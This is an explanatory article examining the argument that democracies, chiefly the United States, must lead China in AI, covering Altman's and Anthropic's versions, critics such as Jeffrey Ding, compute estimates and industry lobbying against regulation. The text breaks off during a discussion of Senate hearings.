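# Democratic versus authoritarian AI: the competition argument in US strategy and its critics

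## What does the argument say?

The competition argument is the claim that democracies must lead in artificial intelligence (AI) because authoritarian states will lead if they don't. People who make the argument mostly use "democracies" to mean the United States and its allies, and "authoritarian states" to mean China. AI companies and US officials have made it since about 2021 in disputes over chip sales, data centres and regulation. Its best-known short statement is an op-ed by Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT developer OpenAI, in *The Washington Post* on 25 July 2024.

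Altman described two futures. In one, the United States and allied nations spread the benefits of AI and open access to it. In the other, "nations or movements that don't share our values" use it to keep and expand their power. "There is no third option," he wrote, as Ma reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (2024). He expected authoritarian governments that took the lead to force companies to hand over user data, find new ways of spying on their own citizens and build cyberweapons for use against other countries. He thought the United States was ahead but could easily lose its lead. To show that the threat was real, he cited Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and China's plan to lead by 2030. Both are statements of ambition and don't show how close Russia or China was to leading.

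He then asked for four things, which Axios set out at length alongside an interview with him:

- Security: companies and the government should work together to stop hackers from stealing training data and model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model.
- Infrastructure: the country should build far more data centres and power plants. Altman compared them with the early fibre-optic and coaxial cables that kept the United States at the centre of the internet.
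- Commercial diplomacy: Washington should make clear how it will apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and which chips, data and code may sit in data centres abroad.
- Global norms: the world needs an institution for AI, perhaps on the pattern of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), or of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses.

GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* called the argument familiar and the requests more detailed than before. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* found the worry about authoritarian control reasonable but compared the requests to a wish list for OpenAI's profits. The request for global norms fits awkwardly with the others, because China and Russia both belong to the IAEA and an agency modeled on it would give authoritarian states a seat. That seems to be something of a third option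 besides democratic or authoritarian control of AI.

### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The set changes with every major release, so a developer's models can drop out of it if the developer stops improving them.

Compute means the advanced chips, and the calculation they perform, needed to train and run AI models. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) points out that granting compute lets smaller groups build models, and restricting it limits what malicious actors can build. US export controls apply the same kind of restriction to states by limiting the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China and some other countries.

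Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The copier needs the other model's answers but not its weights (the trained parameters), so guarding the data centre is only a partial defence. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can run or change it. Developers can hardly take such a model back. Sharing weights with only some people is difficult too. Seger and colleagues recount that Meta limited its LLaMA model to academics and other approved users, and the weights leaked a week later.

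Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Much of the debate's intensity comes from these two ideas. The runner-up in a contest over better translation and search would lose some business, but people who expect AGI soon think the runner-up in a contest over AGI could lose a great deal more.

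### Three claims in one

Altman's op-ed combines three claims. The race claim, a factual one, is that China and the United States are competing to lead in AI. The values claim is that the leader's political system shapes how AI affects people. The lead claim, a strategic one, is that the United States should therefore hold a lead. People have accepted each claim while doubting or ignoring the others.

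The race claim owes much to the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in July 2017. By 2020 China was to be level with the most advanced countries and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 some of its technologies were to lead the world. By 2030 it was to be the world's "primary AI innovation center", with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan acknowledged weaknesses, including in high-end chips and a lack of major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). DigiChina's editors later wrote that foreign governments and markets took notice, and American speeches have cited the 2030 date ever since. But the plan is a poor marker of when the contest began. Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full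 Steam Ahead* (2018) notes that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any target.

China's State Council held the race claim without the values claim. Its plan describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and urges China to seize the initiative. An American strategist could make the same argument, since it doesn't depend on which country is a democracy. Supporters of the values claim could cite other passages in the plan, such as the hope that AI will "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" in time to help keep society stable. But the plan also calls for AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessment.

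Other writers have accepted that competition is under way but doubted that anyone should encourage it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) granted that talk of a race reflected real changes in strategy, as companies competed for a small pool of researchers and states announced plans for world leadership. They warned that both the talk and a real race could lead to corner-cutting on safety and governance and raise the risk of conflict, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. Someone can hold this view and still fully accept the values claim, believing that a Chinese lead would be bad for human freedom but that a sprint to prevent it would be worse.

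Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, called US leadership in AI "imperative" and condemned China's use of AI for abusive surveillance, but they rejected the arms-race picture. They were responding to Andrew Yang, then a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, who had said in a debate that the US was losing the AI arms race. They replied that machine learning is a toolbox with uses ranging from recognising objects to composing symphonies, and that nobody could say what winning would mean. They saw American anxiety about China as insecurity about the country's own power, similar to its insecurity about Japan's economy in the 1980s. They wanted official talks with China and Russia on military AI, and joint work on problems such as pandemics.

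Part of their case is weaker now than it was in 2019. AI was then mostly a collection of separate tools, but today one country can be measurably ahead of the other in general-purpose models. Their question about the finish line is harder to dismiss. A lead in frontier models only shows who is ahead at a given moment, and Altman did not say how large the lead must be, how long it must last or what the leader should do with it.

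People can also argue for a US lead in AI without appealing to values. An American may want US dominance in AI for jobs, exports or military strength and have no opinion about how AI affects people in third countries. Altman came close to this argument in May 2025, when he told a Senate committee that "we want the whole world on the US stack", from the chips up to the applications. Hendrix (2025), in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, set the remark beside Vice President JD Vance's aim of keeping American AI the worldwide "gold standard". A French or Japanese company could want the same for its own products.

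The appeal for a US-led global coalition depends on the values claim. The race claim and a wish to win give Americans a reason to back their own side, but they give a Brazilian or an Indonesian no reason to care which side wins. Only the values claim offers a reason that people outside the US might share.

The three claims together do not settle what the United States should do. In their Project Syndicate column *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos*, Wang and Bequelin accept that a world in which Beijing dominated AI would be more censored and more watched, and they want the United States to prevail. But they deny that this is a reason to spare American companies from rules. They argue that China's system is better equipped for a race to the bottom because no court or legislature restrains the party-state, and that the American advantage lies in products people can trust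 because the law backs them. They agree with Altman about the stakes but disagree with much of what companies have asked for on that basis.

### What "democratic AI" can mean

The values claim leans on the phrase "democratic AI", and the phrase has at least four meanings in this debate.

- AI made by companies in democracies. OpenAI used it this way in a 2025 document on security for partner countries, which speaks of "U.S.-built democratic AI". Altman's remark that democratic AI is ahead because the American political system has empowered US companies also belongs here.
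- AI that people control through democratic procedures. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, defend this meaning. Among the early steps they cite are Meta's Community Forums and Collective Constitutional AI, a project of Anthropic, the rival company that has published its own version of the competition argument.
- AI built to protect civil liberties, for instance by barring governments from using it to amass control over their citizens.
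- AI that is widely available, either to use or to build on. Microsoft meant this when it promised to take AI "from the ivory towers", and so did Stability AI, the maker of an image generator that anyone could download.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail the rest. An American company that sold a police force an unregulated face-recognition tool would be supplying AI that is democratic only by origin. A Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights does well on availability despite failing on origin. Procedure and availability can also conflict, because voters may prefer to keep some systems out of general reach. Seger and colleagues give the example of drug-discovery software, which few people need and which a malicious user could use to design toxins. They conclude that the democratic decision should prevail in such conflicts, and that speakers who only mean "available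 to everyone" should use a less loaded word.

Seger and colleagues surveyed how AI companies talked about democratisation in early 2023 and sorted what they found into four categories: use, development, profits and governance. None of the four concerns the country a model comes from, which is the meaning the competition argument depends on most.

OpenAI's own use of "democratic" shows the change. In May 2023 the company offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defined a "democratic process" as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate and reach a decision by transparent means. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants, on questions such as how an assistant should describe the views of public figures. OpenAI wrote that "no single individual,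 company, or even country should dictate these decisions." It said at the outset that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being, and later picked the ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants.

Fourteen months later, Altman was using "democratic" to describe a bloc of countries. "We need the democratic — small 'd' democratic — world to win here," he told Axios. Reports of his op-ed focus on governments and companies and hardly mention the public that was meant to deliberate in 2023. Someone can consistently want democracies to build the leading systems and citizens to set the rules for those systems. But achieving one is no evidence of achieving the other, and the 2023 programme's position that no single country had the right to dictate is in tension with a plan for one country to lead.

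In 2025, when it announced a programme to build data centres with foreign governments, OpenAI (2025) explicitly defined democratic AI as AI that protects and incorporates "long-standing democratic principles". Its examples were people's freedom to choose how they work with AI, preventing governments from using AI to amass control, and a free market. Apart from the free market, this is mainly the civil-liberties meaning. OpenAI also returned to the meaning based on origin by calling close partnership with the US government the best way to advance democratic AI. Within weeks, in proposals to policymakers, OpenAI (2025) was contrasting democratic AI with China's "autocratic version of AI". Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) observed that people in the United States and elsewhere disagree widely about what the term means.

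The competition argument runs into trouble when it moves from one meaning of "democratic" to another. Altman's evidence of a lead is that American companies are ahead, but his reasons for wanting the lead are less surveillance and more widely shared benefits. Calling AI from American companies democratic doesn't establish that it brings either, because that depends on how those companies and their government act.

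Some who make the argument see the gap. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, wants the United States to stay ahead of China and also to keep AI from concentrating too much power in corporations and the state, a task that GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* ranks among the hardest. Altman has moved in this direction too. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) again describes two futures, but an authoritarian state no longer features in either. Power would lie either with "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" or, decentralised, with people at large, and Altman wanted democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI. If a few American companies built superintelligence and kept control of it, that would count as a victory for democratic AI judged by where it was built, but it is the future that Altman (2026) wanted to avoid.

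## How does the argument run, premise by premise?

Altman's op-ed left most of the reasoning behind the competition argument unstated. Anthropic has published the fullest version so far, first in essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and then in a May 2026 policy paper. Its version is also the easiest to test because it includes dates and numbers.

### The entente strategy

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty. He was less hopeful about politics, and saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy in the way he thought it would favour health. Both sides in a conflict can use it, and it seemed likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on. He concluded that democracies needed to have the upper hand by the arrival of "powerful AI", his preferred term for roughly what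 others call AGI.

Amodei proposed an entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale quickly by training larger models on more compute, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The resulting lead would give the coalition military superiority and let it offer a share of the benefits of powerful AI to any country that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. Amodei likened this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer.

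He called the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union broke up. He presented the strategy as his current guess and credited it to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research institute. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) similarly urged the United States to work with its allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI.

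The plan is vaguest about how it ends. Amodei thought even a temporary advantage was worth having and hoped democracies could make it durable, but he didn't explain how. He also wanted the coalition to bring uncensored information to people in autocracies through channels their governments couldn't block. An autocratic government might well conclude that accepting the bargain meant losing power, and refuse it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, objected in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that "scaling quickly" meant racing to build AGI, which nobody yet knows how to control. He proposed that countries instead build only AI tools that people can control.

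In January 2025, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025) adapted the plan for the incoming administration. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term. He and Amodei expected AI to be smarter than Nobel prizewinners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027. They argued that whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger for decades afterwards, because gains in AI would probably compound.

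The op-ed changed the essay's terms for joining. In the essay, a country earned its share by supporting the promotion of democracy. In the op-ed, countries that China might use to get round export controls could have American chips if they met security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts, which an absolute monarchy could do as easily as a democracy.

Anthropic kept making this case through 2025. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that January, Amodei called export controls "even more existentially important" than before, a line Jordan Schneider quoted when interviewing him for the newsletter ChinaTalk. In December, Chhabra (2025) testified for Anthropic before a Senate committee that the CCP wanted "run-the-table dominance" of critical technologies and had no interest in coexistence. Amodei has since restated the coalition plan in another essay, comparing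 a country with AI facing one without it to marines facing medieval swordsmen, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

### Six premises and two futures

With Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, the plan acquired a target date and a target lead. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. AI able to transform economies and armies will probably exist by 2028, and what governments do before then will settle who leads.
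2. The political system in which developers build the most advanced AI shapes the rules for its use.
3. Powerful AI could free authoritarian governments from their dependence on human enforcers, and the CCP is the authoritarian government best placed to get it.
4. Compute is the input that limits what AI developers can do, and the United States and its allies control the best of it.
5. By closing the gaps in their controls, they may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.
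6. A lead of that size makes safety work, and talks with China about safety, easier than a close race would.

Anthropic then asks American policymakers to do three things. The first is to stop chip smuggling, end Chinese use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, and close gaps in the controls on chipmaking tools. The second is to deter unauthorised distillation, for instance by making clear in law that it is illegal and by helping American labs share information about it. The third is to promote exports of American AI.

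Anthropic illustrates the stakes with two scenarios for 2028, one in which the US government acts on these requests and one in which it doesn't.

| | Washington acts | Washington does not act |
|---|---|---|
| Models | US models lead by 12–24 months, and the lead is growing | Chinese models are a few months behind |
| Adoption at home | American industry, finance and health care use AI heavily | China puts slightly weaker models to work faster, in business and in the army |
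| Markets abroad | Chinese AI companies sell only to a narrow group of autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Cyber operations | Democracies use AI to close off Chinese hackers' routes in | Chinese military hackers gain access to infrastructure in most countries |

In its introduction, Anthropic describes a bad future with Chinese companies "even overtaking America", but in the scenario itself they are still slightly behind. Anthropic put the American lead in May 2026 at "at least several months", so the gap between models in that scenario would be about the same as when Anthropic wrote. The harm would have to come from AI being much more powerful by then, and from China adopting and exporting it more successfully. The argument therefore depends heavily on claims about adoption, which Anthropic supports less fully than its claims about chips.

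Anthropic names four fronts of the competition: intelligence (who has the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience (political stability while AI changes the economy). It ranks intelligence first and sets resilience aside.

The paper also objects to the word "race", though it uses the word elsewhere. A race suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage. This partly answers Pascal and Hwang's complaint that nobody could say what winning would mean. Anthropic also says how large the lead should be, which Altman did not. But if there is no finish line, a lead in 2028 matters little unless it lasts or produces a lasting benefit. Anthropic's answer is a self-reinforcing cycle in which the lead attracts partners, the partners enlarge both the market for American AI and the coalition that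 sets the rules, and the larger coalition strengthens the lead. The cycle could run that way, but partners could also come to resent depending on American suppliers and hedge against it, a possibility missing from both scenarios.

### Rules and enforcers

Anthropic says little about how the country where a model is developed shapes the rules in other countries. The most likely route is through the developer. A government can tell the companies under its jurisdiction what their models may say and whom they may serve, and foreign customers inherit those choices. This works better when customers use a model through the developer's own servers than when they use an open-weight model, which anyone can retrain.

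Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that talk of a wholly American or wholly Chinese AI system ignores how developers actually work. He made this argument in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply published in his newsletter, ChinAI, about two weeks after Anthropic's paper. His example is Perplexity, an American AI start-up that used to offer a version of DeepSeek's R1 model retrained to remove censorship, and now lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Anthropic's partial answer is that Chinese labs seem to be keeping their best models private more often. If that continues, a model's origin will matter more than Ding's examples suggest.

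A ruler who wants to watch everyone needs people to do the watching, and people are expensive and limited in number. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove that limit. Even if it does, this premise gives only modest support to a policy of keeping ahead, because in Anthropic's good scenario China gets the capabilities of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. If those capabilities are enough to automate repression, an American lead delays it in China by a year or two. To achieve more, the United States would have to use the delay, for example to bargain with Beijing or keep Chinese systems out of other countries. Anthropic hopes for both, but it doesn't claim that the CCP would bargain away its means of control at home.

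### Compute, and where the figures come from

Anthropic grants that China has first-rate researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy. It focuses on compute because China is short of it, and because the companies that make the best chips and chipmaking tools are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it cannot yet make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Some observers expect Chinese labs to make up for missing chips with better algorithms, but Anthropic replies that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute.

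To show the size of the gap, Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4% of Nvidia's aggregate computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The figures match those in Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. McGuire multiplied each chip's performance, taken from the two companies' public roadmaps, by an assumed number of chips. The 4% and 2% come from his "aggressive" case, which is deliberately generous to Huawei and assumes it makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his median case, Huawei makes half as many, and its computing power falls to 1% of Nvidia's by 2027. Anthropic presents the aggressive case as a plain forecast, which if anything understates its argument.

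Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, has since estimated Huawei's output from how much memory the company could obtain. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, halfway between McGuire's two cases. In computing power, that equals about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, while Nvidia's own 2026 output equals about 23 million. Huawei's share is therefore just under 4%, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's share could stay around 1% through 2028 if the company has to rely on Chinese-made memory alone. The claim that Huawei is far behind looks solid, since Epoch AI's method and McGuire's give similar answers.

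These percentages compare one year's production by one company on each side, not the total compute of the two countries. Chinese developers also use American chips that they have bought under licence, smuggled in or rented abroad, and Nvidia sells to much of the world. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200 chips under licence in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

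When Anthropic compares countries, it says that with stricter controls, the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It credits this figure to "one study," which its text doesn't name. The figure also depends on a policy that Washington has yet to adopt. It deserves less weight than the Huawei estimates, for which McGuire and Epoch AI set out their assumptions.

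Nvidia, which would gain from looser controls, disputes that the Chinese industry is struggling. A spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability to make competitive AI systems at scale "is a fact", and pointed to leading Chinese models that developers have optimised for domestic hardware. Those models are evidence that Chinese chips are usable, but not that there are enough of them. The Wire China observed that even on Nvidia's numbers, Huawei's output would fall far short of Nvidia's.

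### From several months to two years

If Huawei produces a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, one would expect Chinese models to be more than several months behind American ones. Anthropic attributes the smaller gap to two workarounds.

The first is access to American chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to the *Financial Times*, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. US export controls allow this because they cover the sale of chips but not their remote use.

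The second workaround is distillation. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have set up thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models, and that they also use those models to speed up their own research.

Anthropic infers that the lead would grow if Washington closed both routes. That is plausible, but Anthropic shows no calculation of how a lead of several months would become one of 12 or 24, and writes only that such a lead "may be possible". It also lists talent among the reasons Chinese labs have kept up, and stricter controls would not remove that talent. It is hard to tell how much of the catching up comes from workarounds and how much from good engineering while the workarounds remain open. The remedies also have drawbacks. Ding warns, drawing on the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, that measures based on Anthropic's broad language about distillation could hurt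 American developers. He also expects tighter chip controls to make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, and he is not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer.

### Is there a short window?

The urgency of Anthropic's paper comes from its first premise. If transformative AI arrives by 2028 and its effects follow quickly, the next two years matter more than the twenty after them. In reply, Ding mostly argues against this idea.

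Ding begins with the date. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. By May 2026 the forecast had moved to 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and has heard throughout that AGI was two years away. His experience is a fair warning about people who always find the present moment decisive, but a shift of a year or so in sixteen months makes the forecast imprecise rather than baseless. The earlier forecast has until the end of 2027 to come true, and the four years that Amodei and Pottinger called critical run to the start of 2029.

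Ding's second objection, which doesn't depend on when the technology arrives, draws on his study of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses throughout an economy. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he examined more than ten of them and found that they took a long time to spread. Electrification took decades to change armies, mostly through communication, transport and logistics and less through new weapons. Anthropic writes that a government with a new AI capability in targeting or drone swarms could field it "in weeks, not years". Ding traced that claim to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. He thinks people have overrated AI's role in the drones used there.

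Anthropic's remedy would also be less effective if AI spreads slowly. If countries need twenty years to reorganise around AI, the follower will have similar models for most of that time, so a lead of 12 to 24 months in models would matter less and the country that adopts AI best would win.

Anthropic fears that China would be better than the United States at adopting AI, but Ding thinks the evidence suggests the opposite. He argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at producing them. For example, China has strong cloud computing companies, but Chinese businesses use the cloud at half the American rate. He also finds, in a forthcoming paper, that China lags well behind the United States in getting civilian and military users to share technologies, facilities and personnel efficiently.

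This bears on Anthropic's second scenario, in which China gains the upper hand with slightly weaker models by adopting them faster. Anthropic points to Beijing's AI+ programme for spreading AI through the economy, but the programme is only evidence of what Beijing intends. Ding's evidence is also limited, because cloud adoption is a proxy and AI could spread differently. A small firm, for example, can use a chatbot without first rebuilding its computer systems.

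Ding also rejects the choice between two futures. He worries about AI surveillance, but thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold around the world. He cites the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare such fears to the old American belief that the internet would spread democracy. In both cases, people expected a technology to decide a country's politics. Anthropic could reply that it offered its scenarios as illustrations, and Ding doesn't describe the alternatives he thinks more likely. But the United States could, for example, gain a long lead and share little of it with other democracies, or China could catch up and find few governments that want its methods of control.

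### If AI speeds up AI research

The technologies in Ding's history needed people to improve and install them. With electricity, people had to design better motors and rewire factories. AI might do the equivalent of both itself, which is the best reason to doubt that history is a guide. A ChinAI reader who admired Ding's book made this point in a comment, complaining that the post gave one sentence to the chance of massive improvement on a short timeline.

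The two claims here are that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI and that AI speeds up its own adoption.

The evidence for faster research comes largely from the companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (January 2026) reported that AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. But programming is only part of research. Someone still has to choose the experiments and judge the results, and the experiments still have to wait for chips, so a lab could write ten times as much code and make discoveries only a little faster.

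Faster research would favour the leader even if the lag between the two sides stayed the same. Suppose Chinese labs remain six months behind. If the pace of progress doubles, those six months contain twice as much progress, so the gap in capabilities grows. Anthropic expects the lag itself to grow too, because the side with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments. For that to happen, the leader has to keep its discoveries from leaking. Chinese labs also speed up if they can use American models for their own research.

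On adoption, the best recent example for Anthropic's side is Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026 that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. With its help, Mozilla fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month as it had in an average month of 2025. Mozilla adopted the model in less than a year, rather than over decades. Ding accepts that Mythos is a wake-up call, though he notes that many of Mozilla's systems were already fairly well protected. He also sees some validity in Anthropic's claim that the CCP would have had such a model first if a Chinese lab had built it, since Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might apply, but he adds that those rules are unclear.

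Ding's example is an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and their main job became designing the conditions in which AI agents could work. Ding asks how long the same adjustment would take across a whole economy or army. It's a good question, but the three engineers did adjust, and better models may need less cleaning up after.

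Amodei's view in 2024 was closer to Ding's than Anthropic's is now. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that AI would probably help build more powerful AI, but that the effect would be "smaller than you might imagine", because factors other than intelligence would come to limit what AI could achieve. Armies face many such limits, including the need to buy equipment, train soldiers and decide what to trust.

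The case for a short window is therefore strong for hacking and cyber defence, where the work is already digital and a new model can be useful the day it arrives. It may also hold for AI research, though the public evidence is about code. It is weak for factories, logistics and most of what makes an army effective.

For its full argument to hold, Anthropic would have to show that AI speeds up discovery and not only the production of code, that this widens the gap with Chinese labs, and that the advantage reaches economies and armies before China catches up a year or two later. Ding would have to show that the old obstacles to adoption persist even when AI does much of the work of adoption, and that China will be slow to adopt AI as it was with cloud computing. Both could look at how long organisations outside the technology industry take to put a new model to serious use, and whether that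 time is shrinking.

How soon AI transforms national power matters for export controls because their benefits come early and some of their drawbacks come late. Ding worries that the controls push China to build a chip industry that future controls can't restrict, and there are signs of this. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. These sales don't show that Huawei is catching up, since its customers have few alternatives, and Epoch AI expects its chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. If AI transforms national power before then, China's new chip industry will have come too late to help it. If the transformation takes until the late 2030s, the United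 States will have used its leverage early, and China may by then have the chips to compete.

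## How have AI companies used the argument, and does their case against regulation hold?

AI companies were warning Washington about a race with China years before Altman's op-ed, usually while asking for something. In 2017, Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a later report in the *New Yorker*. He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. The episode appears in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 history of how companies have used the argument.

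The article draws on a study by four authors, including the article's writer and Transformer's editor. The writer called the study forthcoming. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites it as an unpublished paper, *When the chips are down*, dated 28 April 2026. That citation was written in October, so the study had probably not been peer reviewed by then.

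### What companies have asked for

Facebook used the argument against regulation in 2018, before the argument had much to do with general-purpose AI. The Senate had called Mark Zuckerberg to testify about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told senators that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat", and that the US would fall behind them if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. His notes for the hearing included an answer on antitrust, which described US technology companies as a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). In August 2026 Zuckerberg was still stressing the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and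 colleagues).

Defence contractors wanted the government to buy more. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which supplies AI to militaries, has said that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan.

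Transformer reports these warnings alongside the companies' contracts. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The timing suggests that the warnings may have helped the companies sell to the Pentagon, but the Pentagon was already worried about China and might have bought much of this anyway.

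The requests became broader in March 2025, when companies commented on the White House's planned AI Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission and found that every policy proposal invoked the country. The table combines Transformer's account with quotations in Abiri.

| Company | How it described the contest | Some of what it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The CCP is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | A voluntary federal partnership in place of a "patchwork" of state rules; faster data-centre construction; more government use of AI; looser copyright limits on training data |
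| Google | A "global AI competition" that policy will decide | Federal law that overrides state laws on frontier models |
| Anthropic | China is working on powerful AI with both civilian and military uses | More energy for AI; fewer barriers to rapid deployment; federal capacity to assess powerful models |

The items on OpenAI's list have very different connections to China. Data centres add compute, which both sides need. The copyright request is mostly a dispute between AI companies and publishers over money. American developers could suffer if they had to train without books and articles that Chinese developers were free to use, but if they only had to pay for a licence, they could still train on the same text. A well-funded developer could bear that cost more easily than a start-up.

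Anthropic has requested federal testing capacity, which would let the government examine new models more closely. This request fits the competition argument as well as OpenAI's requests do, since an official who thinks AI will decide the balance of power has good reason to find out what each model can do. So the argument alone doesn't settle whether companies should face more oversight or less.

Much of the lobbying has been about state laws. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website urging Californians to contact their assembly members, on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had written that Chinese dominance was the greatest single risk of AI. The bill did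 not become law.

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a larger bill, but Congress did not enact the moratorium. Arbel and Tokson (2026) report in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, a Lawfare essay published on 19 May, that the head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China" and that advertisements for it warned against letting China get the upper hand. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran its own Facebook and television advertisements in 2025. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

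The companies and their investors then turned to elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised over $100 million to back candidates who support its "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. Meta launched two other super PACs, one for California.

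### The argument in Senate hearings

These examples show what companies asked for but reveal little about how lawmakers responded. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines one setting where the two sides met, the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The first three dealt with rules for AI, principles for regulating it and possible legislation. The others covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of company insiders. In all, 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony.

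Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, coded their testimony statement by statement, and grouped the passages by theme. Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses often voiced and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Leach calls the third belief AI nationalism.

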